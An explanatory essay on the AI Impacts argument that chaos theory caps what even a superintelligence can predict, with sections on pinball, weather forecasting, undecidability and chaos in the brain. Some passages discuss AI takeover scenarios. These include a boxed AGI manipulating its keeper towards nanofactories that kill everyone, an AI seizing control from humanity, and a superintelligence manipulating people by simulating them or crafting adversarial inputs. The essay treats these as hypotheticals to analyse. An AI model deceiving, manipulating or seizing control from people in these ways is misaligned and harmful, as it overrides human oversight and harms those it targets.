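# Chaos and the limits of superintelligence: the AI Impacts argument and the replies to it

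## What did Heninger and Johnson argue?

Chaos theory is the study of systems that follow exact rules but cannot be predicted far ahead, because small differences in how they start grow into large differences later. In the spring of 2023, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, two researchers at AI Impacts, used it to argue that there are things no intelligence could foresee, and that some common arguments about advanced AI implicitly depend on such foresight.

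AI Impacts is a research project, based mainly in Berkeley, California, that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014 to answer practical questions about the future of AI. It operates from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Heninger and Johnson were both new to AI Impacts. In a December staff notice, Stewart and Grace (2022) listed Johnson among that year's new research analysts and wrote that Heninger's hiring was still under way. Heninger had earlier worked towards fusion power and had a background in plasma physics, turbulence and chaos theory, according to *Jeffrey Heninger*, a staff profile from MATS, the AI safety research programme that Heninger later joined.

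The investigation came out in pieces over about ten days. Heninger published a worked example, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), on 29 March. Two AI Impacts wiki pages followed on 31 March. *Chaos in Humans* (2023) surveys the evidence for chaos in people, from molecules up to societies. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists the arguments that chaos might change and is intended as "a springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions". The introductory post, Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), appeared on 7 April. There is also a humorous post about birds and quantum mechanics, and a background report, *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability*, on the varieties of chaos, the other ways something can be unpredictable, and how people have learned to deal with both.

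### Laplace's intelligence

Heninger and Johnson question whether there is "ample headroom" above humans at almost everything, which they think people often assume without saying so. Headroom is the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill physically possible. To test the assumption, they use the most generous definition of superintelligence available, a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any task that is impossible for such a mind is also impossible for a less capable one.

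Heninger and Johnson acknowledge reasons for the assumption. It would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum, and machines already beat people at some tasks. The deeper support comes from an old picture of physics. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the situation of every body. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". If the world is like that, more intelligence should keep improving foresight, with no obvious limit.

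Laplace's picture rests on determinism, the idea that a given state of the world allows only one future. Chaos does not contradict this, because chaotic behaviour is always deterministic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008). Much of the confusion comes from treating "determined" and "predictable" as the same thing. Prediction requires knowing the state of a system, and nobody knows the state of anything exactly. In daily life this hardly matters, because approximate knowledge gives an approximate forecast. If you misjudge the speed of a thrown ball by 1%, it lands about 2% nearer or farther than you expected. In a chaotic system, approximate knowledge gives an approximate forecast only for a while.

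The logistic map, a standard example in the field, shows the effect with a one-line formula. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and, in its most chaotic form, repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x), with no randomness involved. A starting value of 0.400 gives 0.960, 0.154 and 0.520 as the first three results, and a starting value of 0.401 gives nearly the same numbers, 0.961, 0.151 and 0.512. By the ninth step, the first sequence has reached 0.92 and the second 0.47. The gap began at 0.001 and roughly doubled per step on average, though not evenly (it shrank between the third step and the fourth).

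Chaos requires more than the separation of nearby paths. Repeatedly multiplying numbers by 1.1 also drives neighbours apart, but they run off towards infinity. Chaotic motion stays within bounds, so paths that have separated must fold back and mix. In ChaosBook, the graduate textbook that Heninger and Johnson recommend, chaos therefore requires both instability everywhere at close range and mixing overall.

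### The prediction horizon

While the error is small, it grows on average like this:

error at time t = starting error × e^(λt)

Here e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda), the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. To find out how long a forecast stays useful, choose the largest error you can tolerate and ask at what time T the growing error reaches it:

starting error × e^(λT) = tolerated error

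Divide both sides by the starting error, take the natural logarithm, and divide by λ:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / starting error)

T is the prediction horizon, and it grows only logarithmically as the starting error shrinks. If errors double every hour and the forecaster's instruments begin with an error one thousandth of the tolerable size, the forecast lasts about ten hours, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times better extend that to twenty hours, and instruments a million times better to thirty. Each further hour requires halving the starting error again. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns", and they are why a vast advantage in measurement or computing can turn into a modest advantage in foresight.

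The speed of chaos is usually quoted as a Lyapunov time, but sources define the term differently. AI Impacts gives it "per bit", meaning the time it takes the uncertainty to double, since each doubling erases one binary digit of what the forecaster knew. ChaosBook uses the same term for the whole horizon T, which is usually much longer.

The growth law is also an idealisation. λ is an average that strictly applies only to infinitely small errors, whereas real errors are finite and stop growing once they are as large as the system itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, scientists and mathematicians have no agreed definition of chaos, and the idea that chaotic systems are unpredictable is "a myth", because forecasters routinely make useful short- and medium-range predictions of them. Laplace's ideal of perfect prediction still fails, but we can't infer much about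 a system's predictability from calling it chaotic unless we also know the rate of growth, the starting error and the error that matters for the purpose at hand.

### From a horizon to a ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson argue that even unlimited intelligence could not bring the starting error arbitrarily close to zero, because some of its sources cannot be removed. Better engineering can shrink the errors that come from imprecise instruments, theories applied beyond where they have been tested, numerical calculations and outside forces. Thermal noise and quantum effects remain, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the quantum rule that a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at once, guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Using that minimum uncertainty as the starting error in the formula gives a prediction horizon that applies to every possible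 mind. For the idealised pinball table in Heninger's post, the horizon is about 12 bounces.

Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some systems that people care about are chaotic, so uncertainty about them grows exponentially.
2. No measurement or calculation can remove all of the uncertainty about their present state.
3. Therefore no mind can predict them in detail beyond a certain horizon.
4. Where skill at a task depends on such predictions, even the best possible performance is limited. The task has a low skill ceiling.
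5. In those tasks, therefore, there is little headroom above humans.

The conclusion about prediction is solid wherever somebody has established that the system is chaotic and that the chaos extends down to the irreducible noise, but it applies only to detailed prediction. Someone who knows the logistic map's starting number to three digits can't say where the map will be after a hundred steps, but can easily work out what share of its time it spends near 0 or near 1. Heninger and Johnson make this point too, and add that a superintelligence could be better than people at such statistical forecasting. They also describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics may be unpredictable: non-stationary chaos, where the pattern of behaviour drifts unpredictably, and multistable chaos, where the system can settle into qualitatively different patterns depending on how it starts. Some regularities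 may survive even there, and a superintelligence might find ones that humans have missed, but it could not recover most of the lost information.

Heninger and Johnson argue that limits on prediction also limit skill, because being good at something often requires knowing what would happen under each available choice. That claim does not follow from physics. It is plausible for many tasks, but it has to be argued task by task.

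The last step also has a gap, because a low ceiling leaves little room for improvement only if humans are already close to it. A horizon of 12 bounces is short, but a player who could see 12 bounces ahead would have a real advantage over one who could see three. Heninger concedes something similar, that a superintelligence with better cameras or more precise machining might predict better than people after 8 bounces. Heninger and Johnson reply that where the physics is clear enough to prove a ceiling, humans can at least find out how far below it they are.

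### Three games

On its wiki page about safety arguments, AI Impacts illustrates the idea with tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligence could do no better. Chess leaves more room for improvement because choosing a good move is hard but possible, and the best machine has been stronger than the best human since 1997. Pinball is supposed to show a low limit on skill. If the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, nobody can plan the next shot, and more intelligence does not help.

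Humans can be close to the best possible performance either because a task is very easy or because it is hopelessly hard, and Heninger and Johnson are interested in the hopelessly hard tasks. Pinball is a slightly awkward example because some people are much better at it than others. Heninger attributes this to professionals avoiding the chaos. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to where they can catch it again. An AI could do the same and react faster. The low limit on performance applies to forecasting the ball's path among the bumpers, which is a different task from scoring points.

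### The story they had in mind

The wiki page opens with a story in which someone keeps an artificial general intelligence in a box and talks to it. It makes a remark that slightly changes the person's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in nanofactories that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this sort of argument "ridiculous" because the effects of the remark must at some point pass through something chaotic, after which no planner could predict where they lead.

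This seems right as a criticism of that particular plan, but it is unclear how many people believed in the plan. Heninger and Johnson admit in a footnote that they had not found an example in writing and were relying on "oral tradition in a community that doesn't value oral tradition". They also say the story is not a crux for many people, meaning few would change their minds about AI risk if they gave it up.

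Heninger and Johnson then turn to stronger arguments. If an AI tried to take control from humanity, people's chance of stopping it would depend partly on how far it exceeded them in the relevant skills. If extra intelligence adds little skill even below the limit set by chaos, an AI slightly smarter than people is less of a threat, and forecasts of how fast AI's lead over people will grow may need to change. They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate and harder to copy in a computer.

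### What they conceded

The page ends with three reasons why the argument about headroom "might not be as powerful as it initially appears". The first is that many of the things people care about involve many interacting variables, and it is hard to prove whether and when such systems are chaotic. Chaos is well understood in fluids. Food webs can probably be chaotic too, but their own chaos is hard to distinguish from the effects of a chaotic environment. For markets, Heninger and Johnson prefer an explanation other than chaos, which is that traders look for patterns and respond to them, so a pattern tends to vanish once someone finds it.

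They also concede that people can sometimes engineer chaos away, or make it irrelevant to what they care about. Engineers make solid objects run on tracks, and city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. Heninger and Johnson expect any intelligent planner, presumably including a superintelligence, to tend to do this, because it is easier to make plans in a less chaotic world.

Finally, feedback control can sometimes steer a chaotic system that nobody can forecast far ahead. The controller measures the system, corrects its course, and measures again. AI Impacts gives two conditions on the page about humans. The controller must be able to put in the same sort of signal as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time, before the path has strayed too far. For example, people can partly influence the weather by seeding clouds if they adjust the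 seeding every day. For these reasons, Heninger and Johnson accept that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones.

Heninger, at least, did not see any of this as a reason to relax about AI. In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, a later AI Impacts overview of personal opinions, Heninger gave a gut estimate of perhaps a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and still supported slowing AI development.

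Heninger and Johnson wrote that many tasks undoubtedly still have ample room for improvement over human performance, and they did not expect superintelligence to be roughly on a par with humans. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued in 2022 that long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction, and that humans with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligent system. Heninger and Johnson thought this unlikely because good rules of thumb are themselves difficult to work out, people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. In their view, Barak and Edelman had shown that the gap in skill may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero.

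## How far ahead can any intelligence predict a chaotic system?

The 12-bounce limit that Heninger gives for pinball rests on a calculation that needs only school geometry, so it is easy to check.

### Twelve bounces

The table has three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The table has no slope or friction, and the ball keeps a constant speed. All that matters is where it hits each disk.

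Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b. If θ is the angle between the path and the line from the disk's centre to the point of impact, then b = R sin θ. Now send a second ball along a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side. It hits the disk at a slightly different angle, and the difference is dθ = db / (R cos θ). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two outgoing paths differ in direction by twice that, 2dθ. They travel at least a distance L before the next disk, by which time they are at least 2L dθ apart:

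new error ≥ 2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db

The last step works because cos θ is never more than 1. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² (about 244 million) times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball you expected to hit the middle of the next disk might miss it.

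A starting error of one micrometre, ten thousand times larger, grows to the same size after about 6 bounces. Ten thousand times more precision therefore extends the prediction by fewer than 6 bounces.

### Does quantum mechanics set the limit?

Heninger's reason for choosing the width of an atom is wrong, at least for an object as heavy as a pinball. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely. In his account, anyone who tried would make its velocity less certain, and the path would become unpredictable after "a similar number of collisions".

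The uncertainty principle requires the uncertainty in velocity to be at least ħ/(2m Δx), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m is the mass and Δx is the uncertainty in position. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, this minimum is about 600 km per second. A pinball weighs about 80 g, roughly 10²⁹ times as much as an electron, so for the same uncertainty in position its minimum is only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s. If the next bounce comes 0.05 seconds later, the resulting error in position is billions of times smaller than a proton.

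Heninger does not calculate where the quantum limit lies, but the calculation is short. Placing the ball more precisely increases the error in its velocity. The total error at the next bounce is smallest when position and velocity contribute equally to it, which happens when Δx = √(ħt/2m), where t is the time between bounces. For this ball, Δx is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m. The error grows by a factor of 5 per bounce, so it reaches the size of a disk after about 22 bounces.

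Heat is a better justification for the atomic figure. At room temperature, random thermal motion gives an 80 g ball a speed of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s, which moves it about 10⁻¹¹ m between bounces. That limits prediction to about 13 bounces. The disks are also made of atoms, so they can't be perfect circles, and even polished steel has bumps many atoms high. A superintelligence could in principle map the bumps and chill the machine, but cooling the machine to four degrees above absolute zero would extend the prediction by only a little over one bounce.

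| Starting error | Size | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| One micrometre | 10⁻⁶ m | about 6 |
| Width of an atom | 10⁻¹⁰ m | about 12 |
| Thermal motion of the ball | 10⁻¹¹ m | about 13 |
| Quantum limit for the ball | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | about 22 |

The factor of 5 is also rough. Heninger leaves out the difference in direction that two paths carry over from earlier bounces, and including it raises the minimum factor to 6.9. Heninger also treats the ball as a point, but a real pinball is 2.7 cm across and fills more than half of each gap. Allowing for both lowers the minimum to about 3, in which case a prediction that starts with atomic precision could hold for 17 bounces.

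Twelve bounces is a reasonable estimate for a warm, solid machine, but it isn't a limit on every possible mind. The conclusion that the number of predictable bounces grows only logarithmically with precision doesn't depend on that estimate. Improving the precision from a micrometre to the quantum limit, a factor of more than a hundred billion, adds 16 bounces.

An appendix to Heninger's post covers the quantum version of the game. The ball becomes a wave packet, a small range of possible positions. The packet's centre follows the path the ball would take without quantum effects, and its width grows at the same rate as the error in the non-quantum game. Eventually the packet covers the whole table, and quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. Heninger thinks that even a superintelligence probably could not do better. The appendix says the packet is several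 centimetres wide after 12 collisions, but a packet at the true quantum limit would take about 22 collisions to reach that width.

### Weather

Heninger and Johnson's main natural example is weather. They write that simulations become useless after about 10 days, meaning they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. That limit is roughly fair for a single detailed forecast, which will eventually put storms in the wrong places. It was already too pessimistic for ensemble forecasting, in which meteorologists run a model many times from slightly different starting states and average the results. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2015 estimate that ensembles have some skill up to about 23 days.

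It is less clear whether the limit comes from today's technology or from the atmosphere itself. If returns to precision are logarithmic, as Heninger and Johnson hold, a forecaster with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as the irreducible noise allows. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes a stricter limit, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

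Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, illustrates the consequence with a model that can forecast seven days ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes. If you halve the size of the boxes, the model can follow smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so you gain only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again gains half as much again, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

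No grid, however fine, extends the forecast past 14 days. If the atmosphere works like this, assuming logarithmic returns overstates the benefit of finer grids, because the returns eventually shrink to nothing. But Palmer also wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property.

The best evidence comes from simulations. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran ICON, a conventional physics-based model, from sets of five nearly identical starting states. They varied the differences between the states from the size of today's errors to a thousandth of that, and counted a forecast as useless once the disagreement between the runs reached a quarter of its eventual maximum. Down to about a tenth of today's error, each improvement extended the useful forecast by a steady amount. Below that, the gains shrank,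 and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Better measurement would therefore still extend current forecasts.

None of the six AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. In some, the horizon kept growing as the error shrank, as if there were no limit to how far ahead the atmosphere could be predicted. In others it levelled off, but only because of numerical noise, which in two cases vanished when the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors.

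AI weather models seem to forecast better when their training data leave out detail that nobody can predict. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that this omission explains both why the models forecast so well and why they lack the butterfly effect. Because the data leave out small, fast motions, a model learns how those motions usually affect the large ones without inheriting their rapidly growing errors. The version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps stays skilful for only 2.0 days and shows something like the butterfly effect. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and each step can add error, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a toy atmosphere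 where they controlled each model's training data.

### A challenge to the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim think that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state in the AI model GraphCast until its forecast matched the later weather. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. In 61 cases that they optimised over a longer period, the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days. They needed to know the later weather to find these starting states, and it is still unknown whether anyone could find them in advance. Still, if a forecast from some starting state can track the real atmosphere for about a month, the atmosphere may be at least that predictable on large scales.

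The adjustments to the starting state might be compensating for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast at that point. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone, adjusted GraphCast itself, and got a similar improvement. A good fit in hindsight therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if both models' forecasts improved. The gap between the two models' average gains narrowed from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the correction is real.

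For now the physics-based simulations seem the better guide, since GraphCast lacks the fast growth of small errors that the two-week limit depends on. But the simulations differ on the exact limit, and others that Vonich and Hakim cite put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### Room below the ceiling

A two-week limit on weather prediction would still leave plenty of room for better three-day forecasts, and AI has recently improved forecasts at that range. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its WeatherNext model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, and compared the gain to about a decade of progress in meteorology. In September, Lowry (2026) wrote in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's model had so far predicted that year's Atlantic and Pacific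 storm tracks better than any other publicly available model, and had also beaten the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

A week before Hurricane Isaias formed, an AI model indicated that it could become a tropical cyclone, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story published by eNCA. The hurricane struck the southeastern United States in October. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can still "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Human specialists decide which models to trust and how to blend their forecasts.

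People have also misjudged the limits of forecasting. In Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, a researcher recalls showing an early version of the AI cyclone model to a hurricane specialist who had once written that predictions of cyclone paths might have reached their limits. The specialist called its performance potentially revolutionary. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models do it with about 40 years.

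None of this refutes Heninger and Johnson, who expected a superintelligence to do better below the limit. The extra day also fits the pattern they describe, in which a large advance in method brings a modest gain in foresight, although a day can matter a lot when evacuating a coast.

### What stays predictable

Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* uses an example to show that long-run averages can still be estimated after detailed prediction fails. The example is a set of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a simple model of chaos. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, a computer can follow the correct path only until about time 35, in the equations' own units. Reaching time 60 took an accuracy of about 10⁻³² at every step. Yet the incorrect paths trace out the same butterfly-shaped figure as the correct one and give good estimates of long-run averages. This is because an incorrect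 path is typically very close to the correct path from a slightly different starting point, so it passes through each region of the figure about as often as it should.

Such knowledge can be enough to act on. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster if the forecast probability of extreme weather passes a preset threshold. Forecasters can also predict only the slowly changing parts of a system. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI weather model to do this, and it beat the leading physics-based ensemble on several measures five to six weeks ahead. That is well past two weeks, but the model does not predict where a particular storm will be.

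Heninger and Johnson say that imitating the typical behaviour of a simple chaotic system is relatively easy. The atmosphere is harder to imitate. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year each. Some became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some failed to maintain the seasonal cycle.

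Statistical prediction relies on the past being a fair sample of the future, which it isn't in non-stationary chaos. The pattern drifts, so collecting more data doesn't help much, because the older data describe a system that has since changed. Even the latest pattern may not hold next year. In multistable chaos, each pattern may have reliable statistics, but the forecaster has to know which one the system will settle into. If the starting state is close to the boundary between two patterns, a tiny error in measuring it can lead to a forecast of the wrong one.

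Multistability seems the less serious of the two. Far from a boundary, an ordinary measurement is enough to tell which pattern will follow. Near one, a forecaster who knows the likely spread of starting states can still give odds for each pattern. Heninger and Johnson are right that a superintelligence couldn't always do better than odds.

### Undecidability

Another limit, undecidability, would remain even for a forecaster who knew the starting state exactly and had unlimited computing power. The clearest example in Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) is another pinball machine. In 1990 Cris Moore, then a graduate student at Cornell, designed an imaginary box of bumpers in which the ball carries out a computation as it bounces. The digits of its starting position are the data, the arrangement of bumpers is the program, and the ball leaves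 the box when the program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever finish, so none can determine whether the ball will ever leave the box.

Laplace's intelligence, which knows every position exactly, could predict Heninger's table for as long as it liked, but it could not answer every question about Moore's. Undecidability means that no single method works for every arrangement of bumpers, though particular arrangements may still be solvable. It also concerns what happens eventually. Anyone with perfect knowledge could find where Moore's ball would be after 12 bounces, or a million, by calculating them one by one.

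Researchers have since found undecidable questions about imaginary quantum materials and fluids, which also depend on something infinite. Moore's ball needs a starting position with infinitely many meaningful digits. In a real machine at room temperature, thermal motion would scramble every digit beyond about the eleventh decimal place of a metre. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the results profound but told Quanta that they "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore disagrees, and other physicists point out that theories involving infinities are essential approximations of the real world. Either way, nobody could build Moore's table, because of the same noise that makes Heninger's unpredictable.

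## Does chaos make people hard to predict and manipulate?

Heninger and Johnson think chaos could make people harder to manipulate or to copy in a computer. They think this because a brain may behave like the pinball table, and random motion among its molecules may grow until it changes what a person does.

In *Chaos in Humans*, AI Impacts calls the claim that everything people do is unpredictable "clearly false" and asks instead whether some of the brain's activity is chaotic. Much of the evidence comes from a more cautious review, *Is there chaos in the brain?*, by Korn and Faure (2003). They found convincing proof of chaos only in nerve fibres, single cells and coupled cells. Results from larger parts of the brain were compatible with chaos but did not prove it.

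### Cells and senses

The best experiments on single neurons use the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for how its voltage changes can produce steady, regular or chaotic behaviour. The real axon behaves similarly, though some experiments stimulated it in ways nothing like what happens in a living squid.

Connecting neurons can also produce chaos. In guinea pigs, cells of the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, act as coupled oscillators, and the uncertainty in their state doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, because about 20 doublings would cancel the gain in precision. But some chaotic neurons become more regular when they join a network.

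In 1998 Crevier and Meister flashed a light at the retinas of larval tiger salamanders. Above 9 flashes per second the retina fired only at every other flash, above 12 it fired at no more than one flash in four, and above 15 its response seemed chaotic. Repeated doubling of a response's period is a classic route to chaos. A simple model, in which each response affects the strength of the next, produced the doublings at roughly the right frequencies.

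AI Impacts gives these frequencies for humans as well, but Korn and Faure report them only for salamanders. In people, period doubling appeared between 30 and 70 flashes per second. Korn and Faure also note that the study did not fully characterise the chaotic stretches with the standard measures. Above 30 flashes per second, the salamander's response became regular again, so anyone who controlled the light could turn the apparent chaos on and off.

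The rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, is a more suggestive example because chaos may have a use there. AI Impacts says the bulb's activity is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit smells a learned odour, with a different pattern for each odour. This would let the bulb store many smells and find the right one quickly. The evidence includes estimates of the activity's dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe it. These were 5.9 in waking but unmotivated rabbits, and fell from 2.3 to 1.13 while a rabbit smelled a learned odour. However, Korn and Faure describe most of the early work of this kind as "far from convincing", because researchers did not yet have good tests for telling chaos from noise.

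### Chaos or noise?

Chaos and noise are hardest to tell apart in the brain as a whole. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up millions of neurons at once. The signal looks irregular, and measures of chaos often come out positive, but noise can also give a positive result.

Researchers therefore make scrambled copies of a recording, called surrogates, which keep some of its simpler statistical properties but lose any deeper rule. If the original scores no higher than its surrogates, the score is not evidence of chaos. Using such tests, most researchers failed to demonstrate chaos in the resting brain, and Korn and Faure write that its EEG is barely distinguishable from filtered noise. They add that the recordings contain some nonlinear structure, which filtered noise alone would not produce. *Re-examination of the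 evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram* (1996) left open the possibility that other measures, or recordings from several electrodes at once, would reveal structure that its calculations had missed.

AI Impacts treats epileptic seizures as the clear case, calling them "clearly chaotic", with uncertainty that doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. This is also disputed. In *On the Evidence for Low-Dimensional Chaos in an Epileptic Electroencephalogram*, Theiler shuffled the order of the nearly identical waves in a recording of one seizure, which destroys any rule connecting one wave to the next. According to Korn and Faure, the shuffled versions closely matched the original on the measures that had seemed to show chaos.

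However, there is some evidence that seizures are chaotic. Pijn compared signals from rat seizures with randomised versions of them and found conspicuous differences. The seizures were therefore unlikely to be just noise, but a regular, non-chaotic rhythm would also differ from its randomised version. More recently, *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* fitted equations to recordings of absence seizures. The equations were chaotic and closely reproduced the data, which makes chaos in seizures more plausible, though non-chaotic equations might fit as well.

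Even if seizures are chaotic, measurements taken during them may not apply to ordinary brains. A recent review, *Automatic detection and prediction of epileptic EEG signals based on nonlinear dynamics*, reports that the measured rate of error growth falls during a seizure, and describes this as a shift from chaos towards order. If so, the doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds would be too long for a healthy waking brain.

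AI Impacts concludes from such figures that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This conclusion confuses the doubling time with the prediction horizon, which also depends on the size of the starting error. If errors double every 0.4 seconds and the copy starts with an error one millionth of the tolerable size, it stays accurate for 20 doublings, or 8 seconds. The exact limit is unknown, but a copy that matched the original for a day would have to stay accurate through 216,000 doublings, and no measurement could be precise enough for that.

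### From atoms to behaviour

Chaos makes behaviour fundamentally unpredictable only if uncertainty grows at every step from atoms to cells, from cells to networks, and from networks to actions. If one level averages the uncertainty out, it does not reach the levels above. In computers, for example, engineers design each bit to stay at 0 or 1 however its atoms move, so a program gives the same result each time it runs from the same state.

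Heninger and Johnson have a good argument that nobody, not even a superintelligence, could follow the motion of individual atoms in detail. Someone who could track every molecule in a gas could let the fast ones through a small gate and keep the slow ones out, making one side hotter without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

It is less clear whether that motion affects what a person does. The channels that let charged particles into a neuron open and close seemingly at random, so chaos has noise to amplify. AI Impacts also mentions birds that seem to navigate by a quantum effect in their eyes, but knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain. It also notes that rod cells in the human eye respond to a single photon, yet the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until it has detected about ten. A threshold like that filters out small disturbances,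 so this example might even be evidence against an effect on behavior.

El Boustani and Destexhe (2009), in *Does brain activity stem from high-dimensional chaotic dynamics?*, compared the activity of individual neurons with averages over many neurons. In awake cats, the timing of individual neurons' signals was indistinguishable from a random process. In a simulated network of 5,000 neurons, seemingly random behaviour in the cells could coexist with more orderly behaviour in the average, and they suggest that brains work similarly. This is some evidence that averaging makes activity more orderly, but not that it reliably removes chaos. When the simulated network was in the state that most resembled a waking brain, its average activity was itself chaotic and involved many variables.

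Heninger and Johnson admit that an unbroken chain is hard to show, but think one likely exists in at least some important part of the brain, some of the time. They conclude more firmly that the brain has no inherently non-chaotic level and that nobody could completely predict or control it. The experiments don't establish this, because they were done on different animals under different conditions, and each covers only one or two links in the chain.

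Whether the irregularity is chaos or noise may not matter much for prediction. AI Impacts makes this point about EEGs, and it seems right, because a forecaster who can't measure the source of the noise can't predict its effects. But the distinction does matter for proving a limit on prediction, because what looks like noise today might come from something that better instruments could measure.

### Manipulating one person

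Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence manipulating someone by building a simulation of that person, trying thousands of messages on it, and sending the one that worked best. This method fails if chaos makes such a simulation impossible. They also think chaos would make it harder to find a strange image or text that reliably triggers a particular response in a person, as researchers can do with some AI systems. In AI Impacts' words, people may be "less hackable than we might otherwise have thought".

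Controlling a person completely would be even harder. Heninger and Johnson estimate that keeping a brain on a chosen path would take corrections more than once per second. If the uncertainty starts with molecules inside the brain, some of those corrections would also have to be microscopic and made inside the brain, which nobody could do by talking.

However, coarser control of neural tissue can work. Korn and Faure describe an experiment on slices of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The cells were firing in irregular bursts, and researchers made the bursts more regular with well-timed electrical pulses. This shows that someone can influence the overall pattern without knowing what each molecule is doing. It doesn't show that the tissue was chaotic, because another group later got similar results in a model that was driven by noise and was not chaotic. Making bursts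 more regular is also far easier than making a person believe something.

People already persuade, deceive and recruit one another without simulating anyone's neurons. A fraudster can use the fact that people who are frightened about their savings often act quickly, and can change the story as the victim reacts, without having to predict the victim's thoughts a day ahead.

Heninger and Johnson accept that much human behaviour is predictable. Some of it may not depend on the chaotic parts of the brain, and some chaos has predictable statistics. People are also good at imagining themselves in someone else's position, because their own brains work in much the same way. Heninger and Johnson think the rules of thumb people learn this way might predict behaviour better than a detailed simulation, just as climate averages beat a weather model for dates far enough ahead. They suspect that even the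 best possible rules of thumb would allow only fairly limited manipulation.

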